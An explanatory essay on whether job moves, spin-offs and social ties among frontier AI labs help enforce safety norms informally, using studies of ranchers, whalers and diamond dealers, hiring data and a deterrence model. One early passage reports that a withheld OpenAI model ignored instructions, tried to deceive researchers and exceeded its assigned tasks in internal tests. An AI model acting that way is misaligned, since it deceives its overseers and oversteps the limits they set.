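# Job moves and social ties between frontier AI labs, and whether they help enforce safety norms

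## What informal enforcement is and what it needs

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, money and staff, but many of their employees know one another because researchers often move to a rival, found new labs with former colleagues and share social circles. Can rival labs hold each other to safety norms without a regulator, and do these ties help or hurt?

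A safety norm is an expectation about careful AI development that labs or researchers hold each other to, whether or not a law requires it. Informal enforcement means getting people to follow a norm without courts or regulators, through gossip, lost esteem, refusal to cooperate or departure.

### The norms at issue

One norm is that a lab tests a model for dangerous behaviour before release and holds it back if it does badly. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised press reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.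 OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, so following the norm meant giving up a product.

Labs also expect each other to publish their test results, usually in a "system card", a formal document on a system's behaviour and risks, but practice is patchy. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a survey of 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Developers published agent-specific system cards for only four of the agents, and no internal safety results for 25.

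Another norm is that a lab keeps to its published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will look for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, critics focused on a line that explicitly makes its commitment depend on what rivals do. The line, quoted by Fortune (2025), says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

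The last norm is that a lab doesn't punish staff who raise concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, used its *AI Safety Index* (2025) to urge Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's transparency. This is a simple case of informal pressure, in which an outsider names one company and holds up its rival as an example.

Labs keep these norms unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies, with grades from B- to F for safety frameworks and from B to F for governance and accountability. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades warrant some caution because, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has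 long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A bad grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond.

The law already covers some safety norms. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework still contains the internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Informal enforcement would have to work without legal backing for those practices and for companies that no such law covers.

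### Stray cattle and contested whales

The theory of how people keep order without law owes a good deal to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County, in rural northern California. He conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982, about how neighbours settled disputes over cattle that wandered onto other people's land. Cattle owners were legally liable for the damage in some parts of the county but generally not in others. Ellickson reported in *Of Coase & Cattle* that this difference had almost no effect on how people behaved. Nearly everyone believed that owners were responsible for their animals wherever they strayed, and in most years no one filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock in the county's courts.

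Suppose a rancher is slow and rude about fetching a steer that has been eating a neighbour's grass, and the neighbour tells other people. This is gossip, meaning talk, true or false, about the conduct of people or organisations that are not present. Those who hear it think less of the rancher, which lowers his reputation, meaning what others believe about how he has behaved and will behave. If they then stop helping him mend his fences, they have imposed a sanction, meaning a penalty for breaking a norm. In a similar real case, one resident told Ellickson that he had deliberately spread word of a rancher's bad manners in collecting some strays, and that an apology followed.

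Gossip was only the mildest measure. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal if it came back.

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the book that grew out of this fieldwork, Ellickson calls a group "close-knit" when its members share informal power widely and the information they need to control one another circulates easily among them. In a passage that Lardner (2005) quotes in *RFC re "Order Without Law" (Ellickson)*, he adds that to achieve order without law, people must have continuing relationships, reliable information about past behaviour, and effective countervailing power, meaning the ability to hit back.

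Informal enforcement failed with one rancher in the county, Frank Ellis. He ran thousands of cattle loose, and they held up traffic for as long as an hour and caused half a dozen collisions. Everybody knew about it, but Ellis did not care what his neighbours thought. They then complained to the directors of the county cattlemen's association, guessing that he would at least mind the opinion of other big ranchers, but he didn't mind that either. The association's president thought this was because Ellis hadn't been in the county very long.

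Ellis finally acted when an elected official threatened to back an ordinance making cattle owners in the area liable for trespass damage. He put up three miles of fence, which cost perhaps $10,000. A few months later, with his banks seizing his herd, he left the county and ordered his men to tear the fence down. Gossip had failed because Ellis had no relationship at stake that he valued, and even the official's threat worked only while he had a future in the county.

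Whalers, unlike ranchers, were rivals in the way that AI labs are. A single whale could fetch more than $2,000 at a time when an American family earned $600 to $800 a year, and ships met far from any court. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, found that crews nevertheless followed rules about who owned a whale that more than one ship had chased. In the Greenland fishery, a whale belonged to a boat for as long as the boat's line held it. Crews hunting the livelier sperm whale tended to let the first ship to land a harpoon keep its claim while it stayed in fresh pursuit. Under both rules, it was fairly clear when a claim began and ended, which left less to quarrel about. Some AI safety norms are similarly clear (a lab either published a system card or it did not), but others, like "test adequately", plainly are not.

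People in the whaling trade, like those in the AI industry, also socialized with rivals and went to work for them. Officers of rival ships visited one another at sea for hours at a time, captains from the same small port were exposed to gossip about misconduct on a voyage, and by 1812, 149 men from Nantucket, the great American whaling port, had commanded British ships. Such men could spread news of who had cheated. They presumably also brought their skill at catching whales, and Ellickson's article has no evidence on whether the news or the skill mattered more. American whalers went to court more often once their industry began to decline, which Ellickson interprets as a sign that they had stopped expecting to deal with each other for long.

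Reviewers of Ellickson's *Order Without Law* found weaknesses that bear directly on AI labs. The anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, objected that the evidence on gossip was anecdotal, because Ellickson relied on residents' own statements that they gossiped and that it worked. She also doubted that power in the county was widely shared, since established ranchers had ties to local officials that newcomers lacked. Herbert Jacob complained that Ellickson never explains how to tell a close-knit group from a looser one, and doubted that whalers from scattered ports qualified. The whalers' visits at sea and shared ports partly answer that doubt, but the theory still lacks a threshold, so it can't be used to determine whether the staff of competing AI companies are close-knit enough.

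A deeper problem is that the norms may not protect outsiders. Ellickson predicts that close-knit groups develop norms that benefit their own members. His account of the whaling rules assumes that whalers would ignore the risk of overhunting. Most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm don't work at an AI lab, so a close-knit group of AI researchers could effectively enforce discretion or loyalty to friends rather than caution. For safety norms to prevail, members must already care about outsiders or believe that they would be harmed too.

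### Researchers and companies

Captains and cattlemen were individuals, or close to it, but AI has both norms among researchers and norms among companies, which are easy to confuse. Peers can shun a researcher by declining to collaborate, advising a friend against hiring him, or no longer inviting him to social events. The penalties for a company that commits a breach (an act that breaks a norm) are different, and can include recruits turning it down, customers or partners going elsewhere, or the loss of goodwill among journalists and lawmakers.

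Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this kind of cost. Choi and Baker (2015), in *Contract's Role in Relational Contract*, recount a 1960s survey of business executives by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay. He found that firms in long relationships rarely looked at their written agreements and kept their commitments because they wanted to be known as good partners. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, identify the loss of future business as the main sanction in such cases, but call Macaulay's evidence for it sketchy. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that reputation can keep traders honest even when any given pair seldom meets, provided that the community knows how each has behaved. That knowledge becomes too expensive to gather in a large community, but an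 institution, such as the private judges of medieval trade, can make reputation work with much less information. Public grading of AI labs looks like an attempt at something similar.

The comparison with trade is limited because a lab that skips a safety test may not have wronged anyone who pays it. A buyer who receives rotten cloth has been wronged and can stop dealing with the merchant. The lab's customers, by contrast, may even get a better product sooner, and they'll punish the lab only if they care about the norm for its own sake or fear that the next failure will harm them.

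The job market connects the two levels. Researchers' disapproval affects a company when candidates refuse its offers and employees quit, which is why ties between staff might matter so much. But a bad reputation at one level need not carry over to the other. A careful engineer can work for a lab that has dropped a commitment without losing friends, and a lab with an excellent reputation can employ someone whom everyone in the field distrusts. Companies also watch rivals in a way that individuals need not, as OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements shows. OpenAI has since promised in a policy statement to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Enforcing such a promise requires someone to notice when a lab breaks it and to make the lab regret it.

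### The case for a central authority

The answer also bears on whether dangerous AI needs a central authority over every lab, such as a licensing agency or an international regulator. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for such an authority in 1651. He held that whoever performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition" (quoted by Klein and Leffler). Applied to AI, the argument is that a lab that delays a model for testing loses the market to one that does not, so every lab will skimp on safety until somebody can stop them all. Ellickson answered in his book that Hobbes "was much too quick to equate anarchy with chaos" (also quoted by Lardner). *Anarchy, Order, and the Law* stresses that people mostly deal with the same people repeatedly, which changes how it is in their interest to act.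 If informal order works among AI labs, the argument for a central authority is weaker. It still has some force, because Ellickson claimed only that close-knit groups manage their everyday problems well, and he left out ground rules such as the ban on murder. A farmer who loses hay can get even next season, but a breach that led to a catastrophe might leave no later chance to punish it.

One view is that ties between labs spread news of who behaves badly, so labs can keep to safety norms without a law or regulator. The opposing view is that the same ties carry technical know-how to competitors, intensify the race and weaken people's commitment to any lab's rules. The two views differ on what people at different labs tell each other, whether a bad reputation has consequences, how much capability competitors gain when people change labs, how these moves affect loyalty, and whether labs can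 limit leaks without silencing reports of misconduct.

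## How people, founders and social circles connect the labs

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, left it for Anthropic in 2024 and moved again five months later. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he was joining a start-up, now called Thinking Machines Lab, run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In about half a year, Schulman had worked with colleagues at three competing companies. People with contacts like his might pass on technical secrets, warnings about misconduct or both, but only between labs that people move between.

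### Moves from lab to lab

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that the British company Zeki Data compiled from public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A researcher who stayed at DeepMind may well have former colleagues at all three.

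According to Zeki, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is from a later period than the other labs' figures, and it covers only part of the quarter because Zeki gathered its data in August.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast each lab is growing, not just on how much people like working there. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. If one grows by 30% and the other by 150%, the first hires four people for every one who leaves and the second hires 16. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind, so much of the gap between their ratios would exist even if their staff quit at the same rate.

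Zeki found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but DeepMind probably did better than that, because the percentages are shares of groups of different sizes. If DeepMind hires about 200 people for every 100 it loses, it gains about 31 of these specialists and loses about 19.

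A year earlier, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure retention. Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted these ratios for the size of each lab. If it didn't, they partly reflect the larger number of people who could leave a larger lab. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team explains some of the gap.

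DeepMind came within two points of Anthropic on SignalFire's measure but was far behind it on Zeki's. The results are compatible because SignalFire measured whether new recruits stayed in 2023 and 2024, while Zeki's ratios cover 2025 and 2026 and also reflect how fast each lab was hiring. A lab can keep most of its recruits and still have a low ratio if it isn't growing much.

Both sources have limitations. SignalFire relied on what people wrote about themselves, left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and could not separate Meta's AI researchers from the rest of Meta. Zeki excludes managers and executives, and Nolan warns that it may undercount everyone else. Some moves may also show up late. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind enforces noncompetes that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months,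 during which they stay on full salary. Those researchers might still list DeepMind as their employer.

In late 2026 some well-known staff left Anthropic for OpenAI, the reverse of the usual direction. Catherine Wu, who ran the product side of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, left to manage OpenAI's core products, according to now Finance's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, a story from the Hong Kong Economic Journal. She had left Anthropic once before, in July 2025, when she and Boris Cherny, the tool's creator, went to the software company Cursor and returned two weeks later, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, left Anthropic in October 2026 and announced on November 26 that he had joined OpenAI, according to Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026).

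Two departures from one product team don't reverse the overall flow, and Wu's would not appear in Zeki's figures because she was a manager. People have also kept moving to Anthropic. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that runs the first and largest stage of model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). But the moves of late 2026 show that the direction of the flow can change, and Anthropic's public share sale may change it further. On the day trading began, Palazzolo pointed out in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of the company's staff were about to become millionaires.

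### New labs and old colleagues

When an engineer moves from one lab to another, staff at the two labs have one more acquaintance in common. A spin-off, a new lab whose founders left an existing one, creates many such ties at once because founders tend to recruit former colleagues. Most of the best-known spin-offs came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Spin-off | Launched | Founders and where they came from |
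|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others, from OpenAI |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind; Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI, with two partners |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, from DeepMind |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati and others, mostly from OpenAI |
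| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | David Silver, from DeepMind |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, from Google DeepMind |

Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI because they thought it was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. Founders can also bring many colleagues from their old lab to a new one. When Murati announced her company in February 2025, 20 people had already joined it from OpenAI, and by that June the team had about 60 people.

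DeepMind's spin-offs have ties to each other as well as to DeepMind. Antonoglou of Reflection AI worked directly with Silver on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and both men now run companies that compete with DeepMind and potentially with each other. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind researchers who start companies often take friends along.

People who leave a lab to found a rival sometimes return. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), though the two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Lilian Weng also left Thinking Machines that summer, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI. She was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars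 have a loyalty problem*.

Other founders have gone to a third company instead. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025, and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, has lost a co-founder to Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). OpenAI has also recruited Ruoming Pang, a senior AI researcher, from Meta (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). A founder who returns to OpenAI or joins Meta knows how the start-up worked and who is still there, so its former staff can pass on news about it as well as compete with it.

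### Co-authors, teachers and housemates

Employment records show who changed jobs but not who knows whom. Some people and organisations have made their ties public, most often by signing a paper together.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, then all at Google, wrote *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, an influential paper on machine translation. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence, while Vinyals and Le stayed at Google until they left for Discovery Loop. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its eight authors have also scattered. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, and Niki Parmar had earlier joined Anthropic.

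The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is breaking up in a similar way. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. A paper's author list records who worked together, and part of that group can later move to a competitor.

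Staff at rival labs have also written papers together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) described an important safety technique, in which an AI system is trained by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano of OpenAI worked on it with Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Leike later moved to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive.

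Some ties go back to graduate school. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supervised the doctorates of both Sutskever and Jimmy Ba, who later co-founded xAI. But two people who shared a supervisor several years apart may hardly know each other. Conferences bring former students and co-authors back together. The largest, such as NeurIPS, publish accepted papers with the authors' affiliations, so anyone can see which labs took part, but not who talked to whom.

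The best-documented household tie involves Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and published a note about its relationships with the company's staff. Dario Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. Four years later the Amodei siblings helped launch Anthropic, which became a rival to OpenAI.

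The rationalists, a community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, overlap with effective altruists and have an even older link to the labs. Yudkowsky is one of the labs' harshest critics, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building AI with general abilities, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's post is evidence of influence rather than friendship, and people who share an intellectual background wouldn't necessarily trust each other with news about their employers.

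Shared housing may be more common than such disclosures suggest. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a June 2025 Wall Street Journal passage reporting that rival researchers have lived in the same San Francisco group houses and discussed papers there that might lead to the next breakthrough. The passage gives no numbers. Organisations tend to disclose personal ties when they see a conflict of interest, so the public record over-represents senior people and large grants. It shows that some close relationships cross company lines, but not whether ordinary engineers have any.

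### The shape of the network

How far news or know-how spreads depends on the pattern of ties as well as their number. If five labs all exchange staff with one another, people at each lab will know people at all the others. If four of them exchange staff only with the fifth, people at those four labs have no direct way to share information with one another.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined this pattern for AI jobs in general in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They started with about 535 million employment records and labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. When someone left such a job for a firm with a different parent company, the researchers counted a link between the two firms. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010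 to 2022.

Hiring from AI jobs became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among companies that recruited at least one person from an AI job, the top tenth's share of these recruits rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. In other kinds of work, the top tenth's share was higher and stayed near 83%.

In AI, companies with more past recruits also gained new ones faster, and the advantage was more than proportional, though only slightly in the West. Li and colleagues' estimates imply that a company with twice as many past recruits gained new ones about 2.06 times as fast in the United States and about 2.36 times as fast in Southeast Asia. Outside AI, the advantage was a little less than proportional in all three markets. The researchers note that past hiring may not itself be the cause, since some firms may be more attractive or have more money to spend.

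The leading firms nevertheless changed often. Li and colleagues measured how central each firm was to its network using PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it recruits from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%, and in Southeast Asia 32.0% and 79.8%. If frontier labs change at a similar pace, they may lack the continuing relationships that Ellickson thought informal order needs.

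The American network looked more like a set of hubs than a ring. It contained 2,255 firms in 2022, and the best-connected one exchanged staff with 711 others. The more partners a firm had, the less often those partners exchanged staff with each other. Hubs also tended to exchange staff with firms that had few partners rather than with other hubs. In such a network, much of the news about employers would have to pass through people at a few large firms.

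When a firm's score for its position in the network rose by one standard deviation, its valuation the next year was about 2.3% higher, after allowing for its assets and workforce size. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because recruits bring useful knowledge, but accept that a company with good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

The study's findings don't describe the frontier labs directly. It covers all kinds of AI jobs, and its ten most central American firms in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors as well as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. It also stops in 2022, before most of the growth and movement that Zeki recorded. It includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic and treats DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet.

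The frontier labs are probably more tightly connected than AI employers in general. Most people who leave DeepMind go to three competitors, and people also move between OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Meta to OpenAI. Axios describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem in which companies invest in one another, buy each other's services and rely on the same cloud providers. Axios's description is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, and nobody appears to have published a map of the frontier labs comparable to Li and colleagues' map.

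### Labs at the edge

A lab far from San Francisco can still be closely connected to the core. According to Zeki, DeepMind made 49% of the hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% of them three years later. Anthropic and Mistral, a French company, gained the most. Mistral therefore recruits in the same market as the American labs, and its founders came from two of them. In Asia and the Pacific, the companies gaining ground include Sakana AI of Japan, Sarvam AI of India and ByteDance of China. Companies like these may recruit mainly from their home markets, which would give them fewer ties to the core.

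Chinese labs seem to be the furthest from the centre, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues did not build a network for China, and they excluded every move between companies in different markets. SignalFire left out DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, and Zeki's published figures don't include how many people move between Chinese and American labs. Because of these gaps, Chinese labs would look isolated even if they were well connected.

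Better evidence comes from the careers of DeepSeek's own researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the people named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, so most of these researchers would have had little chance to form the friendships that link OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. About a quarter, however, had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

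Some senior people at Chinese labs previously worked at American labs or studied in the United States. In 2025, ByteDance recruited Yonghui Wu from Google to lead its AI research, and Tencent made the former OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao its chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student of Hinton's. In 2019, Yang co-wrote two widely cited papers on language models with Quoc Le, now a co-founder of Discovery Loop.

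## The case that these ties help enforce safety norms

On the optimistic view, friendships and job moves between labs partly substitute for a regulator. Suppose a lab skips half of the safety tests it promised to run, to release a model before a rival. Outsiders can't see this, but the engineers who run the tests can. Some of them complain to friends at other labs, and one or two take jobs there and explain why they left. An engineer with offers from this lab and another then chooses the other. A researcher drops a plan to write a paper with the lab's staff, and someone who would have recommended the lab to a job-seeker no longer does. If the lab's managers expect this, they run the full tests in the first place.

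People seldom have to carry out a threat that works. A lack of boycotts and resignations could therefore mean either that labs fear for their reputations or that there is no real threat to them. Telling which is true requires checking earlier steps, such as whether news of a breach reaches rivals' staff and whether they act on it.

### When a breach doesn't pay

Let g be what a lab gains from a breach, and let b be the benefit of good standing in each period, such as a year of easier hiring. A lab that loses its good standing gives up b in every later period. It cares less about later losses, so it weights the next period by δ (between 0 and 1), the period after that by δ², and so on. The total loss is δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1−δ).

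The lab may not lose all of this. The news gets out with probability p, and only a share s of the people who hear it act on it. If the damage is proportional to that share, the expected loss is p·s·δb/(1−δ), and the threat deters the breach when

g ≤ p·s·δb/(1−δ).

This is a version of a standard result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) uses a version in which each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate, 1 + g for cheating a cooperator, and nothing if both cheat. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, cheating is worthwhile only when g is greater than δ/(1−δ). The condition for labs is the same, except that it allows for the possibility that news doesn't get out or that people don't care.

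The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition. With δ at 0.9 and b at 1, a lab that lost its standing completely would lose 9.

| Staff at other labs | p | s | Largest gain that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually hear, usually act | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.32 |
| Usually hear, seldom act | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.62 |
| Seldom hear, usually act | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| Seldom hear, seldom act | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.54 |

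If a period is a year, the threat in the top row deters any breach worth less than about four years of good standing, while the threat in the bottom row deters only breaches worth less than about half a year. Because p and s are multiplied together, the threat deters little if people hear about breaches but don't care, or if they care but never hear about them.

The threshold also depends on how long the lab expects its reputation to matter. If δ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the threshold in the top row drops from 4.32 to 0.48. A lab might have a low δ because it is short of money, or because it believes the race will be over in a couple of years. The top threshold also falls, to about 1.17, if δ stays at 0.9 but people forgive the lab after three periods.

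### Why people who weren't harmed would punish

In the example of the skipped tests, the lab has not wronged most of the people who punish it. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed how such punishment can support cooperation in a community whose members keep changing partners. A victim may never meet the cheat again, but other people still punish the cheat. They can refuse to help the cheat when they meet, or they can choose to deal with someone else, a distinction made in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*. AI researchers can do both, by withholding favours and by picking a different employer.

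Kandori shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. As Wolitzky explains, anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, their later partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it hurts the person who began it. This would be a terrible way to enforce AI safety, because if one lab skipped its tests, every other lab would respond by skipping its own. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements works a little like this.

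Such contagion also breaks down if a few people will cheat whatever happens. Wolitzky describes a proof, by himself and Takuo Sugaya, that cooperation in a large anonymous community collapses almost completely if each member has even a small chance of being someone who always cheats. When many members already cheat, one more makes too little difference for anyone to notice, so each member has little reason not to cheat. Being able to recognise one another doesn't help enough if any given pair seldom meets. Each meeting shows a member how only one other person behaved, and learning about everyone takes so long that punishment comes too late to deter anyone.

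Gossip about named people solves this problem, because two members who tell each other what they think of everyone else can pass on news about the whole community in a single conversation. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation is then possible under fairly mild conditions, provided that (1−δ) log N is small, where N is the number of members. The logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand, so the community's size isn't much of an obstacle.

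Kandori's other main result is that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members if each of them carries a label, such as a reputation or a membership, that others can see and that changes with the member's conduct. A lab's name can serve as such a label. An engineer who moves to a rival can, over a few lunches, change her new colleagues' opinions of her old employer and of dozens of people who work there.

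The sociologist James Coleman explained why norms are easier to enforce when the people who hear about a violation also know each other. He called this property of a network "closure." Suppose a lab's conduct alarms two researchers at different companies. If they are strangers, each must decide alone whether to refuse to work with the lab, and each may worry about being the only one. If they are friends, they can compare what they have heard, agree on a response and give each other credit for carrying it out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* cites Coleman, among others, for the claim that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other's conduct accurately.

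Evidence from rural western Kenya fits Coleman's argument. According to Wolitzky, the economists Miguel and Gugerty used the minutes of school committee meetings to study how committees treated parents who were behind on fees. In ethnically mixed areas, committees put less pressure on these parents, and the schools had less money. The economists argued that people have dense ties within their own ethnic group, which make sanctions possible there but not across groups. Similarly, if AI researchers had friends only at their own company, they might be unable to sanction people at other companies. The optimistic view therefore requires more closure among frontier labs than Li and colleagues found among American AI employers in general.

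### Why people pass on the news

Telling others about a breach takes effort and can be risky, while the benefit goes to everybody. McAdams (1996), in *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail*, argues that people do it anyway because they enjoy gossip. They like passing on news about people they know to other people they know, so it spreads even if nobody rewards them for it. McAdams argues that gossip also helps a group work out where a norm's boundaries lie. This could be useful for a norm as vague as "test adequately", because researchers who argue about whether a rival's tests were good enough are also deciding what "good enough" means.

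McAdams also points out that members of a close-knit group need not live near each other. Sharing an occupation can be enough, as in his example of law professors, who meet at conferences and talk online. AI researchers resemble law professors more than ranchers in this respect, though many of them also live in the same city.

Important news may not spread through gossip, because people may have more fun repeating a story about a colleague's pay or love life than one about a shortened safety test. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* adds that if many people must learn of a violation before the punishment has any effect, there may be no punishment at all. That is less of a worry for AI labs, because a lab can suffer noticeably if just two or three of the researchers it most wants turn it down.

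### The diamond dealers

Diamond dealers in New York were rivals, but they regularly trusted each other with valuable stones and kept order largely without the courts. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, found that a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" were enough to make a deal binding. Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. The club required its 2,000 members to bring their disputes to its own arbitrators, and it fined or expelled anyone who went to court instead.

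The club's rules raised p, s and b. The club raised p by bringing dealers together in a trading hall where they exchanged information as much as stones. It also displayed each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object. The rules raised s because expulsion didn't depend on each dealer deciding separately to shun the offender, and because the world's 20 diamond clubs had agreed to enforce one another's judgments as far as local law allowed. The value of good standing, b, was high because a dealer without access to a trading club had trouble getting a steady supply of stones.

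The dealers also had ways to limit unfair damage to reputations. The arbitrators kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly, so a dealer who made amends could keep a good name. Dealers who believed they were victims of baseless gossip posted letters on the club's bulletin boards to rebut it.

Much of Bernstein's case supports organised enforcement rather than friendship alone, and AI labs have gossip but no club like the one Bernstein describes. McMillan and Woodruff (2000), in *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order*, argue that large or anonymous groups usually need an organisation to spread word of breaches and coordinate the response. Stories change as they pass from person to person, and unless someone checks them, a trader can threaten to accuse an innocent partner. Their surveys of firms in Vietnam and five formerly communist countries in Europe give more support to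 informal ties. Only 9% of the Vietnamese managers thought they could use the courts to enforce a contract, compared with 87% in Romania, and they found that social networks and gossip took the place of courts that didn't work. Many AI safety norms can't be enforced in court, so the labs' position is a little like that of the Vietnamese firms.

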